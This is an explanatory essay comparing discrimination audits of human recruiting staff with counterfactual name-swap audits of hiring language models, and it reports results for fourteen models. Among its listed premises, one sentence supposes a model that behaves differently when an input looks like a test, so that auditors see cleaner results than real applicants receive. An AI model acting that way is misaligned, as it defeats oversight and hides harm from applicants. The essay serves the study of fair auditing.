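# Is a Single Deployed Model Easier to Audit for Discrimination Than a Pool of Human Staff?

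## What has to be proved, and why a model might make it easier

An audit for discrimination checks whether a decision-maker puts people at a disadvantage over race, sex or another legally protected trait. For most of the history of such audits, the decision-makers were people, such as recruiters, loan officers and letting agents. Employers, lenders and landlords now use software for much of this work, and often a single model screens every applicant. Some economists and legal scholars think this change could make discrimination easier to prove. Hiring is the best place to examine their argument because researchers have run almost the same experiment on people and models. For example, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen large language models (the technology behind chatbots) using a design that economists had earlier used on large US employers.

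A woman applies for a sales job and is rejected. The firm might use a pool of twenty recruiters, one of whom turned her down, or a single model that scores every application and scored hers below the cut-off. Either way, she suspects that a man with the same record would have got an interview. She would have to prove the same thing in both cases, but her means of proving it would be very different.

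### Two kinds of unlawful discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. In US employment, the rule against it comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars an employer from refusing to hire anyone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". An employer can break this rule without malice. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of a firm that prefers white salespeople because its customers buy more from them, and a firm that prefers male managers because, in its experience, women leave sooner. Both firms break the law even if their beliefs about customers and women are accurate.

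A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case in which the company's intentions were not decisive. As Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, the company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance.

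Title VII now requires the plaintiff to identify a particular practice and show that it causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt. If nobody can separate the elements of a decision process, a court may treat the whole process as one practice, which could matter for models.

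The federal government no longer supports the theory of disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that a 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the theory. In June 2026 the Justice Department also declared the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that Title VII itself has not changed and that private and state-law claims survive. But employers now find it harder to decide whether to keep testing their hiring tools for disparate impact.

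Suppose the applicant learns that a firm interviews 12 per cent of the men who apply and 8 per cent of the women. That gap proves neither kind of discrimination. If the men had more sales experience on average, a recruiter who ignored sex would also produce a gap. To prove disparate impact, she still has to name the practice that caused the gap, and the employer may have a good reason for that practice. Title VII also expressly does not require employers to give anyone preferential treatment to correct a numerical imbalance. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the whole task as one of attribution, in which an investigator has to work out whether a disparity came from the selection rule, the goal behind the rule, the information that went into it, or differences in schooling and circumstances that existed before anyone applied.

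### The counterfactual question

For disparate treatment, attribution depends on whether the answer would have differed if only the trait had differed. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 U.S. Supreme Court ruling on what "because of" means in Title VII, the majority described this test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". A Title VII plaintiff can also win on less, by showing that the trait was "a motivating factor" alongside others. The test is a poor guide to disparate impact, because a Duke Power worker with no diploma would be denied promotion whatever his race.

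Investigators look for discrimination in two basic ways. A matched test compares how a decision-maker treats two applications that are alike except for a signal of the protected trait, usually a name. A record audit statistically compares outcomes between groups in the decision-maker's real decisions.

With twenty recruiters, it is hard to prove discrimination either by testing their decisions or by asking for their reasons. An investigator can't hand a recruiter the application she rejected this morning, now with a man's name on it, and expect a fresh reading. The investigator can send in two similar applications, but any difference in treatment may come from the changes in wording that keep them from looking like copies, or from which recruiter happened to read which file. Repeating the test many times averages out the luck, but the result is an average over the pool, which doesn't establish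 what happened to one applicant. A recruiter asked for her reasons may lie, and Kleinberg and colleagues draw on a large body of psychology to argue that she may not know them herself. A manager who explains that he chose people who seemed like "good workers" could mean almost anything.

Record audits of people often fail because there are too few decisions to analyze. If a firm has hired ten people into a job in five years, and twenty qualifications might matter, no statistical method can show whether the firm passed over a woman for a similarly qualified man.

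Large samples bring a different difficulty, which is choosing what to control for. Jung and colleagues show this with 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by the New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44 per cent of the white people they stopped, 57 per cent of the Black people and 58 per cent of the Hispanic people, a raw gap of 13 to 14 percentage points. Controlling for everything officers had recorded before the frisk cut the gap to 3 or 4 points, while controlling only for the estimated chance that the person was carrying a weapon raised it to about 15. The recorded factors included "furtive movements" and others that correlated with race but predicted weapons badly, so holding them constant hid much of the disparity. The lower figure bears on disparate treatment and the higher one on disparate impact, so an analyst has to decide which is at issue before choosing the controls.

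### The case for the model

Kleinberg and colleagues concede that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code. They say this is mathematically impossible, not just too tedious, so one has to run the algorithm to find out. But they write that an investigator with access can run it as often as necessary and examine how its makers built it, neither of which is possible with people.

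Someone could resubmit the rejected applicant's own application to the model, changing only her name to a man's. This kind of matched test of a model is called counterfactual probing. The tester doesn't need to invent a similar applicant, and differences between recruiters can't distort the comparison because the same model judges both versions.

The word "algorithm" tends to hide the difference between a model and the procedure that produced it. Kleinberg and colleagues call the model the "screener" and the procedure the "trainer". The screener takes in an applicant's details and returns a score, such as predicted sales. The trainer produces the screener by searching records of past employees for the rule that best predicts some outcome. People have to choose that outcome, the facts about applicants to supply, and the records to learn from, and they have to set up the training. They must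 make these choices explicitly because the trainer cannot run otherwise. For example, it needs a recorded outcome, whereas a manager can look for "good workers" without defining the term. An investigator can therefore experiment on the screener by changing its inputs, and investigate the trainer by going through those choices and asking the people who made them to justify them.

In their example, a firm prefers male managers. The law treats that preference the same whether a person or an algorithm applies it, but they argue that it is considerably easier to prove in court when an algorithm does. The training procedure shows whether the trainer had access to applicants' sex. If it did not, the preference may have come in through a proxy for sex, which an investigator can look for using the stored data and the screener. If someone has tampered with the screener, an outsider can retrain from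 the same data and see whether the new screener is markedly more accurate. A model can also help with disparate impact. It can produce several rankings of the same applicants, and the firm can calculate how much predicted performance it would give up under each one to reduce the disparity. Such a figure is rarely available in arguments about business necessity.

In an appendix they write the attribution as a formula. Let $D(v)$ be the average of some quantity $v$ in the advantaged group minus its average in the disadvantaged group. Let $f$ be applicants' true productivity and $g$ the outcome that the designers chose to stand for it. The designers supply only a reduced set of facts, $r$. A rule $h$ applied to those facts is what they are trying to estimate, and $t$ is the rule that training in fact delivers. Then

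$$D(t \circ r) = D(f) + [D(g) - D(f)] + [D(h \circ r) - D(g)] + [D(t \circ r) - D(h \circ r)]$$

The left side is the gap in final scores. The right side is the real difference in productivity plus the amounts added by the choice of outcome, the choice of inputs and the training procedure. Suppose men and women sell equally well, but the firm trains on managers' ratings that favour men by four points. Then $D(f)$ is 0 and the first bracket is 4. If the inputs and training procedure add nothing, the final scores favour men by four points, entirely because of the ratings.

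The middle terms of the formula cancel, so it is true by arithmetic. That makes it useful as a checklist but poor for measurement. Nobody can calculate $D(f)$ from a firm's files, because a firm learns how people perform only if it hires them, and past managers decided whom to hire. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem and say that it had received relatively little systematic study.

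The argument also depends on someone having kept the evidence. Their framework applies where the trainer, screener and training data are all fixed and stored. It does not yet cover systems such as web search or online advertising, which retrain so fast that their operators may keep no usable snapshot. They want the law to make firms store every component, including training data, and make it available for examination and experiment. They do not consider the cost outlandish, since US law made firms keep records of every transaction in the swaps market after the 2008 crash. Without such safeguards, they warn, detecting discrimination could become harder than it is now. They repeated the condition a year later in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020), which promises easier detection only "with the right changes to legal and regulatory systems".

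Language models fit this picture imperfectly. The 2019 paper describes a screener that learns from past workers to predict a stated outcome. Jung and colleagues point out that language models are trained very differently, through a process nobody fully understands, and that their hiring recommendations are not guaranteed to be valid estimates of productivity. An employer who rents such a model has no trainer of its own to inspect and can't identify a spreadsheet column that the model predicts. This makes the argument about inspecting how the model was built much weaker, but the argument about experiments still applies, since anyone with access can change the name on an application and run it again.

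A more modest version of the claim is easier to defend. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) accepts that plaintiffs can examine human decision-makers through affidavits, testimony and tests for bias, and argues only that this almost certainly costs more than examining a model.

### One economist, two audits

By 2019, Sendhil Mullainathan had audited both human and algorithmic decisions for discrimination. His newspaper column *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) compares the two audits. In a 2004 study, he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers fictitious résumés under distinctively Black or white names. They built a bank of invented applicants, collected job advertisements every day, faxed résumés, set up telephone numbers with voicemail, and waited months before they had anything to analyse. They found bias on average but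 could not say that any one firm was at fault. The second study, which was new at the time, examined an algorithm that many US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. This audit was a statistical exercise, which he described as the equivalent of asking "what would you do with this patient?" hundreds of thousands of times. He and his co-authors traced the bias to a single design choice and built a prototype that would correct it.

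The two studies contrast sharply, but they differ in the auditors' access as well as in the decision-maker. In *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, a talk given earlier that year, Mullainathan (2019) said that researchers very rarely get to study such an algorithm from the inside, as his team had. The employers in the résumé study had not agreed to be audited. The algorithm was easy to audit partly because someone had given the auditors access, which a rejected applicant does not have. Mullainathan said that the benefits depended on "proper regulation", including careful storage of all the inputs and a well-funded agency with trained auditors, and that the United States did not have it.

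### Six premises

The rejected applicant is better off facing the model only if six things are true. None has to hold perfectly, because the alternative is a pool of twenty recruiters whose decisions nobody can rerun.

1. **Someone can run the decision again.** That takes the whole deployed system, meaning everything that produced the decision: the model version, its instructions and settings, any data it retrieved, the score threshold, and any human who could override the result. It also takes a system that gives the same output for the same input, or nearly so.
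2. **The test does not distort the answer.** A model that behaves differently when an input looks like a test will give an auditor a clean result that real applicants never enjoyed. Recruiters can spot a fake application as well.
3. **The test captures the discrimination that matters.** Swapping a name can expose disparate treatment. It would have found nothing wrong at Duke Power.
4. **Opacity does not block proof.** Kleinberg and colleagues hold that running a model makes up for being unable to read it. That is more convincing when the dispute is over whether a trait changed the outcome than when it is over why.
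5. **The injured party can get access.** The employer and its software vendor hold the model and the records, and both have reasons to keep them private.
6. **Courts can use the result.** A judge has to accept that a rerun with an altered application is evidence about the original rejection, and that the law holds this defendant responsible for it.

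## Matched tests of human staff

Researchers who test people for discrimination have to send them new applicants. Some send real people with invented circumstances, and others send only paper.

### Paired testing

In paired testing, two trained people who differ in race or another protected trait apply for the same home, loan or job, in person or by phone. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) ran these tests nationwide on landlords and estate agents in 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012.

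HUD's *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* used recently advertised homes in 28 metropolitan areas. Researchers paired a white tester with a Black, Hispanic or Asian tester and gave both similarly good qualifications as tenants or buyers. Each tester contacted the agent, arranged a meeting, asked what was available and went to see it. The researchers compared how many homes the agent mentioned to each tester and how many the agent showed them.

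*Minority Renters Face Discrimination in Housing Search* (2013), a summary by the National Low Income Housing Coalition, reports that in rental tests pairing a Black tester with a white one, agents mentioned more homes to the white tester in 27.5 per cent of tests, more to the Black tester in 18.5 per cent, and the same number to both in the remaining 54 per cent. When testers posed as buyers, agents mentioned 17 per cent fewer homes to Black testers than to white testers and showed Black testers 18 per cent fewer, according to Fair Housing NC's *Study Finds More Subtle Housing Discrimination Persists in US*.

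The 9-point difference between the 27.5 per cent of tests that favoured the white tester and the 18.5 per cent that favoured the Black tester is good evidence of discrimination in the rental market as a whole. But a single pair of visits is weak evidence against a particular landlord, even when the two testers report very different treatment. Probably few of the landlords who favoured the Black tester preferred Black tenants. It is more likely that a flat came free between the two visits, or that the testers met different agents. If luck explains every test that favoured the Black tester, and is equally likely to favour either tester, it also explains about two thirds of the tests that favoured the white tester (18.5 divided by 27.5).

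Paired tests can also understate discrimination. HUD notes that in most housing markets it assigned minority testers higher incomes than minority homeseekers had, so real applicants could face more discrimination than its results show.

Paired tests for jobs follow the same plan. *Ethnic and gender discrimination in the private rental housing market in Finland* describes how researchers match applicants on traits such as sex, education and physical appearance, send them to apply in person, and count the responses or offers each receives. In the 1990s, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman criticized the method because testers know what the test is for and may behave accordingly. Researchers also can't match testers on everything an interviewer might notice.

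### Correspondence studies

A correspondence study replaces live testers with fictitious written applications. Researchers signal the trait in each application, usually with a name, and record who gets a reply. *Perceived warmth and competence predict callback rates* traces the method back to the 1960s. Researchers can randomly assign the names to résumés, so the applicants under each name are equally good on average, which nobody can guarantee with live testers.

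In the best-known example, published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent two résumés with white-sounding names and two with Black-sounding names to each of 1,112 job openings in Boston and Chicago. Employers called back 9.4 per cent of the white applicants and 6.3 per cent of the Black ones. The contact gap, which is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive response, was 3.1 percentage points. White applicants therefore received about 50 per cent more callbacks.

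With only four applications per job, the study could not single out individual employers. For *London Calls?*, researchers applied to 3,195 British jobs shortly after the Brexit referendum but sent each employer only one application, partly to reduce the risk of detection. That design can estimate an average gap, but it cannot show that a particular employer treated two applicants differently, because no employer saw two.

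### An experiment on 108 employers

In 2019, Kline, Rose and Walters began a much larger experiment, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They applied to the same companies repeatedly to find out which ones discriminate. They chose 108 large employers from the Fortune 500 and its subsidiaries, with roughly 15 million workers in total. For each company, they aimed to find 125 entry-level vacancies, each in a different county, and to send eight applications to each vacancy. By April 2021, after a pause of several months for the pandemic, they had sent more than 83,000 applications to about 11,000 jobs.

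The researchers sent the eight applications in four pairs, usually a day or two apart to avoid suspicion. Within each pair, one applicant had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. The researchers counted a first name as distinctive if more than 90 per cent of people with it are of one race. They also randomised sex, age and other details, gave every applicant a plausible local work history, and answered any personality test so that the applicant would pass. They monitored the applicants' phone numbers and email addresses for 30 days.

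Employers contacted 24 per cent of the applicants overall, 25.1 per cent of those with white names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names. After adjusting for other features of the applications, Kline and colleagues put the contact gap at 2.1 points. That is about 9 per cent of the Black contact rate, a much smaller proportional gap than Bertrand and Mullainathan's, but with so many applications, chance is not a credible explanation. White applicants had the higher contact rate in 12 of the 13 months of the study.

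Men and women had almost exactly equal contact rates on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The standard deviation of the gap across companies was 2.7 points. An auditor who checked only the average would have missed this discrimination. Neumark, Bank and Van Nort found a similar pattern in a 1996 paired test of restaurants, in which expensive restaurants discriminated against women and cheaper ones slightly preferred them.

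The racial gap also varied between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, although there was no sign that any company favoured Black applicants. The worst fifth of companies accounted for 46 per cent of the contacts that Black applicants lost. These differences persisted across the five waves of applications. Company gaps predicted from the first three waves had a correlation of 0.7 with the actual gaps in the last two, after allowing for noise. A company can evidently have a stable racial gap even though many people make its decisions.

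#### Picking out 23 companies

To find out which companies discriminated, Kline and colleagues tested each of the 108 companies separately. If none had discriminated, about five would still have failed the test by chance at the usual 5 per cent level. Thirty-one failed, so many of them must have discriminated, but the test alone could not identify which ones.

The researchers therefore controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged companies that do not discriminate. From the overall pattern of test results, they estimated that at most 39 per cent of the companies, or about 42, did not discriminate against Black applicants. They then tightened the threshold until a non-discriminating company had a 2.57 per cent chance of being flagged. At that threshold, they would expect to flag about 1.1 of the 42 by chance. They flagged 23 companies, and 1.1 is just under 5 per cent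 of 23.

So the researchers could name 23 companies and expect to be wrong about roughly one of them, without knowing which. The number depends little on the estimated share of companies that do not discriminate. Even if that share were 60 per cent, 20 companies would remain on the list. The choice of test matters more. The 23 come from a one-sided test, which looks only for discrimination against Black applicants. A two-sided test, which also allows for companies that favour them, leaves 8. The one-sided test seems reasonable because the data gave no hint of companies favouring Black applicants, but a company's lawyer would surely question the choice.

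The companies on the list had large estimated gaps, from 2.8 to 9.5 points. The sample included eight car dealers and auto-service companies, and six of them were on the list. With at most 1,000 applications per company, the margin of error was too wide to identify most companies with small gaps.

The 2022 paper did not name the companies. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) named them and graded 97. Companies with the worst grade contacted white applicants about 24 per cent more often than Black applicants, on average, compared with 3 per cent for those with the best grade. The paper cautions that the grades are not legal findings that any company broke the law. The experiment covered only entry-level jobs and employers' first contact with applicants, so it could miss discrimination at interview. The law is unsettled on how organisations that send fictitious applicants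 can use the evidence.

#### How many jobs discriminate

A company's average gap could come from a slight bias everywhere or a severe bias in a few places. Kline and colleagues could not tell exactly how many jobs were involved, but they could work out a minimum. If $\Delta$ is the average gap across jobs and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true gaps, then the share of jobs that discriminate, $\varphi$, satisfies

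$$\varphi \geq \frac{\Delta^2}{\sigma^2+\Delta^2}$$

The average gap was 2.0 points and the standard deviation was 7.3 points. After a small correction for sampling error, the formula gives 7 per cent as the minimum share of jobs that discriminate. This minimum assumes that every discriminating job has the same gap, so 7 per cent of jobs would have a gap of nearly 29 points and the rest would have none. If the gaps are smaller or vary between discriminating jobs, more jobs must discriminate. Among the 23 companies on the list, the minimum was 20 per cent.

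#### Central recruiting and hiring software

Centralised recruiting was the strongest predictor of a small racial gap. Kline and colleagues measured it by counting the different phone numbers a company used to call applicants back, relative to the number of jobs that produced a callback. Companies that called from fewer numbers had much smaller gaps. The researchers suggest that companies with more sophisticated personnel departments may replace individual discretion with rules.

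This finding is encouraging for anyone who wants to replace twenty recruiters with one model, since a single model is about as centralised as recruiting can get. But it is a correlation, and centralised companies may differ in other ways. A biased central rule also affects every applicant.

The experiment also offers some evidence about software. Outside providers ran the hiring websites of 83 of the 108 companies, and such providers often advertise automated screening. If their software caused much of the discrimination, companies with the same provider should have had similar gaps. The standard deviation between providers was only 0.6 points, against 1.9 between companies, so providers account for about 10 per cent of the variation. (The paper prints 0.1 per cent, a decimal slip.) Companies that required cognitive and personality tests did not have significantly different gaps from those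 that did not.

From 2019 to 2021, the choice of hiring platform explained little of why some large employers discriminated more than others. This result does not rule out discrimination by automated screening. Kline and colleagues grouped companies by provider, but two companies with the same provider may use its screening tools differently or not at all. A bias common to every provider would also not show up in the comparison.

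### Why a market-wide gap does not convict one employer

An employer in one of these studies who calls both white applicants and neither Black applicant may be discriminating, but an employer who ignores race will sometimes do the same by chance. Kline and Walters (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt*, estimated how strongly such a pattern suggests discrimination.

They treat each job as having two fixed callback probabilities, $p_w$ for white applicants and $p_b$ for Black applicants. Each application is then like the toss of a weighted coin. If researchers send $L_w$ white and $L_b$ Black applications, the probability that the employer calls exactly $c_w$ of the white applicants and $c_b$ of the Black ones is

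$$\binom{L_w}{c_w}p_w^{c_w}(1-p_w)^{L_w-c_w}\binom{L_b}{c_b}p_b^{c_b}(1-p_b)^{L_b-c_b}$$

This is the ordinary binomial formula, applied once to each group. A job discriminates, in their definition, when $p_w \neq p_b$.

The definition concerns what the employer would do over many applications, so it may not match what happened to any one applicant. A discriminating employer may reject all four fictitious applicants, leaving no evidence of bias. Like a regulator, Kline and Walters ask whether an employer is worth investigating. They acknowledge that courts usually want to know whether a particular plaintiff suffered discrimination.

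The coin-toss assumption could also fail if an employer calls the first good applicant and ignores everyone else, because the callbacks would not be independent. Kline and Walters looked for this behaviour in a Mexican experiment that sent eight applications to each job, and found no sign that the order of applications mattered. They expect the assumption to fail if someone sends hundreds of applications to one job, because the employer would be overwhelmed. An auditor therefore can't solve the problem of small samples simply by sending more and more applications to the same vacancy.

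#### Two white callbacks and no Black ones

If an unbiased employer receives two white and two Black applications and calls back exactly two of the four applicants, all six possible pairs are equally likely, because the employer ignores race. Only one of those pairs consists of both white applicants. The suspicious pattern, in which both white applicants and neither Black applicant get a callback, therefore occurs one time in six whatever the employer's overall callback rate, which is much too often to justify an accusation.

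The other jobs in the experiment supply the missing evidence. In an earlier version of the work, Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, did the calculation for Bertrand and Mullainathan's data. Among jobs that called exactly two applicants, they estimated that at most 56 per cent did not discriminate. The pattern of two white callbacks and no Black ones made up 34 per cent of these jobs. Bayes' rule, which turns such figures into the probability of innocence given the evidence, then gives

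$$P(\text{no discrimination} \mid \text{two white, no Black}) \leq \frac{1}{6}\times\frac{0.56}{0.34}\approx 0.27$$

Employers discriminated in at least 73 per cent of the jobs with this pattern. If employers ignored race, the pattern would appear in about 17 per cent of the jobs for which they called two applicants. It appeared twice as often, and the excess must be due to discrimination.

The same pattern was stronger evidence of discrimination in a 2015 experiment by Nunley and colleagues, who sent four applications to each of 2,305 openings for recent college graduates. From the results, Kline and Walters estimated that employers were discriminating in at least 85 per cent of the openings where they called two white applicants and no Black ones.

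The 85 per cent figure calls for some caution because it depends on the choice of model. Kline and Walters also fitted a simpler model to the same data, in which about 17 per cent of jobs involve severe discrimination and the rest involve none. Under that model, the probability for the same pattern is 62 per cent. An employer might reasonably complain that four phone calls should not produce such different probabilities. It might also object that much of the case against it comes from how other employers behaved. Such evidence is a good way to decide whom to investigate, but an uncomfortable basis for finding one employer liable.

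#### What ten applications would catch

More applications per job would give a regulator more direct evidence. Using their simpler model, Kline and Walters simulated an experiment that sends five white and five Black applications to each job. The simulated regulator investigates only when the probability of discrimination exceeds 80 per cent.

Under this rule, the regulator would catch about 7.5 per cent of the jobs where employers discriminate and wrongly flag fewer than 0.2 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 jobs, about 170 would involve discrimination. The regulator would catch around 13 of these, miss more than 150, and investigate one or two innocent employers. Giving the Black applicants better résumés than the white ones raises the detection rate to about 10 per cent, because a preference for the white applicants is then harder to excuse. With only four applications per job, the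 80 per cent rule catches almost no discriminating employers.

The regulator could lower the standard of proof, but then most of the accusations could be false. In the four-application design, a conventional significance test at the 1 per cent level amounts to investigating employers whose probability of discrimination is only 33 per cent. Kline and Walters call their results promising for enforcement, and I agree where a regulator has thousands of employers to choose from. But the method misses nine out of ten discriminating jobs, so it is not much help to someone who wants to know about one particular employer.

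### A pool of twenty recruiters

Now suppose that one firm has twenty recruiters, and that applications reach them at random. Every recruiter calls back 25 per cent of white applicants. Eighteen of them also call back 25 per cent of Black applicants, but two call back only 5 per cent. Those two have a contact gap of 20 points, which is enormous. For the pool as a whole, the Black callback rate is

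$$\frac{18\times 25 + 2\times 5}{20} = 23 \text{ per cent}$$

The firm's gap is therefore 2 points, and its callback rates nearly match the averages Kline and colleagues found across 108 employers.

An outside auditor who wants to detect this gap needs a large sample. The usual target is 80 per cent power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap if it is real, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if it is not. The number of applications needed in each group is approximately

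$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_w(1-p_w)+p_b(1-p_b)]}{(p_w-p_b)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 sets the power. With callback rates of 25 and 23 per cent,

$$n = \frac{7.84\times[(0.25\times 0.75)+(0.23\times 0.77)]}{0.02^2} = \frac{7.84\times 0.3646}{0.0004}\approx 7{,}100$$

The auditor would have to send about 7,100 white and 7,100 Black applications to one firm. Kline and colleagues sent at most 1,000 applications to any firm, so their experiment would probably not have detected discrimination at this one.

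Matching can reduce the number of applications needed. When both applications in a pair go to the same decision-maker, the pairs that get the same answer cancel out, and the comparison depends on the discordant pairs, in which one application succeeds and the other fails. The margin of error Kline and colleagues achieved suggests that about 2,400 applications per group could be enough. But matching helped them so much because callback rates varied greatly between the jobs they tested. It would help less with twenty recruiters who have similar standards, because their callback rates would vary less and the two applications in a pair might go to different recruiters.

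Even with a successful test, the auditor would learn only that the firm has a gap of about 2 points. The totals would look the same whether two recruiters accounted for the whole gap or all twenty had a gap of 2 points each. The firm should deal with the two people in the first case and change how everyone works in the second.

By the same formula, an auditor who knew which recruiter read each application would need about 46 applications per group to detect a 20-point gap in a single recruiter. Testing all twenty recruiters would require a stricter threshold, because otherwise the auditor should expect to wrongly accuse about one of the eighteen unbiased ones. That raises the number to roughly 88 per group for each recruiter, or about 3,500 applications in total. The auditor would then need only a quarter of the original sample and would learn which two recruiters were biased.

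An outsider can rarely test an individual recruiter this way. Kline and colleagues chose vacancies in different counties partly so that the same person would seldom handle more than one of them, which meant they could study companies but not individual recruiters. A firm could log who handles each application and run the test internally, but it would still have to send each recruiter 176 invented applicants without anyone noticing.

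Finding a biased recruiter would still not show whether race decided a particular applicant's rejection. Each of the two biased recruiters rejects 95 per cent of Black applicants and would have rejected 75 per cent of them had they been white. Assuming that no applicant does better for being Black, race made the difference for 20 of every 95 Black applicants these recruiters reject, or 21 per cent. If a rejected Black applicant cannot find out which of the twenty recruiters read the application, the chance that race made the difference falls to 2 in 77, or less than 3 per cent.

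## Matched tests of one model

If the firm replaces its twenty recruiters with one model, an auditor can resubmit the same application under a different name, a method called counterfactual probing. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Zhenyu Gao, Wenxi Jiang and Yutong Yan used this method to repeat the experiment on 108 large employers, testing fourteen language models instead.

### How counterfactual probing works

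Gao and his co-authors started with about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs, chosen to match the companies in the earlier experiment. For each advertisement they built four pairs of fictitious applicants, making 24,024 pairs in total. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. Only their names differed, one distinctively white and the other distinctively Black. The names came from the lists that economists had used to test human employers.

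The researchers then submitted each applicant to the model separately. Each time, they told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The model received the company's name, the job title, the location and the date of the advertisement, followed by the applicant's details. The researchers set the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls the randomness in a model's choice of words.

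As in a matched test of people, the contact gap comes entirely from the discordant pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In the 1,396 discordant pairs, it accepted only the white applicant 953 times and only the Black applicant 443 times. Dividing the difference of 510 by all 24,024 pairs gives a contact gap of 2.12 percentage points.

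McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain such an imbalance. If race made no difference, each discordant pair would be like the toss of a fair coin, and about 698 of the 1,396 should favour each side. With $b$ for the pairs that favour the white applicant and $c$ for those that favour the Black applicant, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(953-443-1)^2}{1{,}396}\approx 186$$

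The 1 in the numerator is a small correction for working with whole numbers. Chance alone would produce a statistic above 3.84 less than 5 per cent of the time, and would almost never produce one as large as 186.

These tests depend on putting both names on the same application. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that the Black names ended up on weaker applications in the part of their audit that used reworded instructions. Black applicants in that part seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white applicants on a five-point scale. When the researchers compared names on shared applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

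### What an auditor can do with a model

Researchers who test employers have to disguise their matched pairs and space them out. A model normally has no record of earlier requests, so unless the system stores them, an auditor can send identical text within seconds.

The test is also fast and very cheap. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) audited medical decisions using 37,440 responses from commercial services, which took two days to collect and cost $14.68, or about 0.04 cents each. By comparison, Kline and colleagues spent 13 months sending applications to employers.

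Testing a model doesn't require deceiving staff or wasting their time, so an auditor can use real people's applications, which no researcher could ethically send to employers under false names. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request. They used 801 applicants' files, each containing a résumé and a transcript of a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each file, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and other clues.

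An auditor can also check that the test itself works. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to identify each applicant's race and sex, and in most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90 per cent of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to their results to see whether their analysis would detect them. It measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller one was too wide to rule out zero. They could therefore estimate roughly what size of bias their audit would miss.

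### Results for fourteen models

The table gives the results of the race test. A positive gap favours white applicants, and a negative one favours Black applicants. The 95 per cent interval shows the range of gaps that fit the data reasonably well.

| Model | Answered yes (%) | Contact gap (points) | 95% interval | Only white accepted | Only Black accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91 | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 | 953 | 443 |
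| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | −0.35 | −0.73 to +0.02 | 1,099 | 1,183 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48 | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 | 381 | 527 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | −0.70 | −0.94 to −0.44 | 404 | 571 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52 | −0.16 | −0.40 to +0.07 | 428 | 467 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40 | −0.37 | −0.73 to −0.01 | 926 | 1,016 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13 | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 | 1,382 | 1,421 |
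| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44 | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 | 985 | 1,234 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58 | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.07 | 786 | 881 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49 | −1.04 | −1.32 to −0.73 | 543 | 792 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78 | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 | 871 | 904 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53 | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.47 | 193 | 354 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65 | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 | 511 | 895 |

The gap for GPT-3.5-turbo is almost the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among human employers. (Gao and his co-authors use 1.6 points for the employers, but 2.1 is the headline result of the original experiment.) The similarity is partly superficial because the employers contacted 24 per cent of applicants, while the model accepted 91 per cent. The model rejected about 10 per cent of Black applicants and 8 per cent of white ones.

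Nine of the thirteen later models favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although the results for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are no longer significant after correcting for testing fourteen models at once. The other four had no clear gap, and their intervals rule out a gap of more than about 0.3 points in favour of white applicants.

The results for sex were similar. Gao and his co-authors compared 48,048 pairs of men and women on each of thirteen models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the twelve later models, ten favoured women and two had no clear gap. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women most strongly, by 5.80 points.

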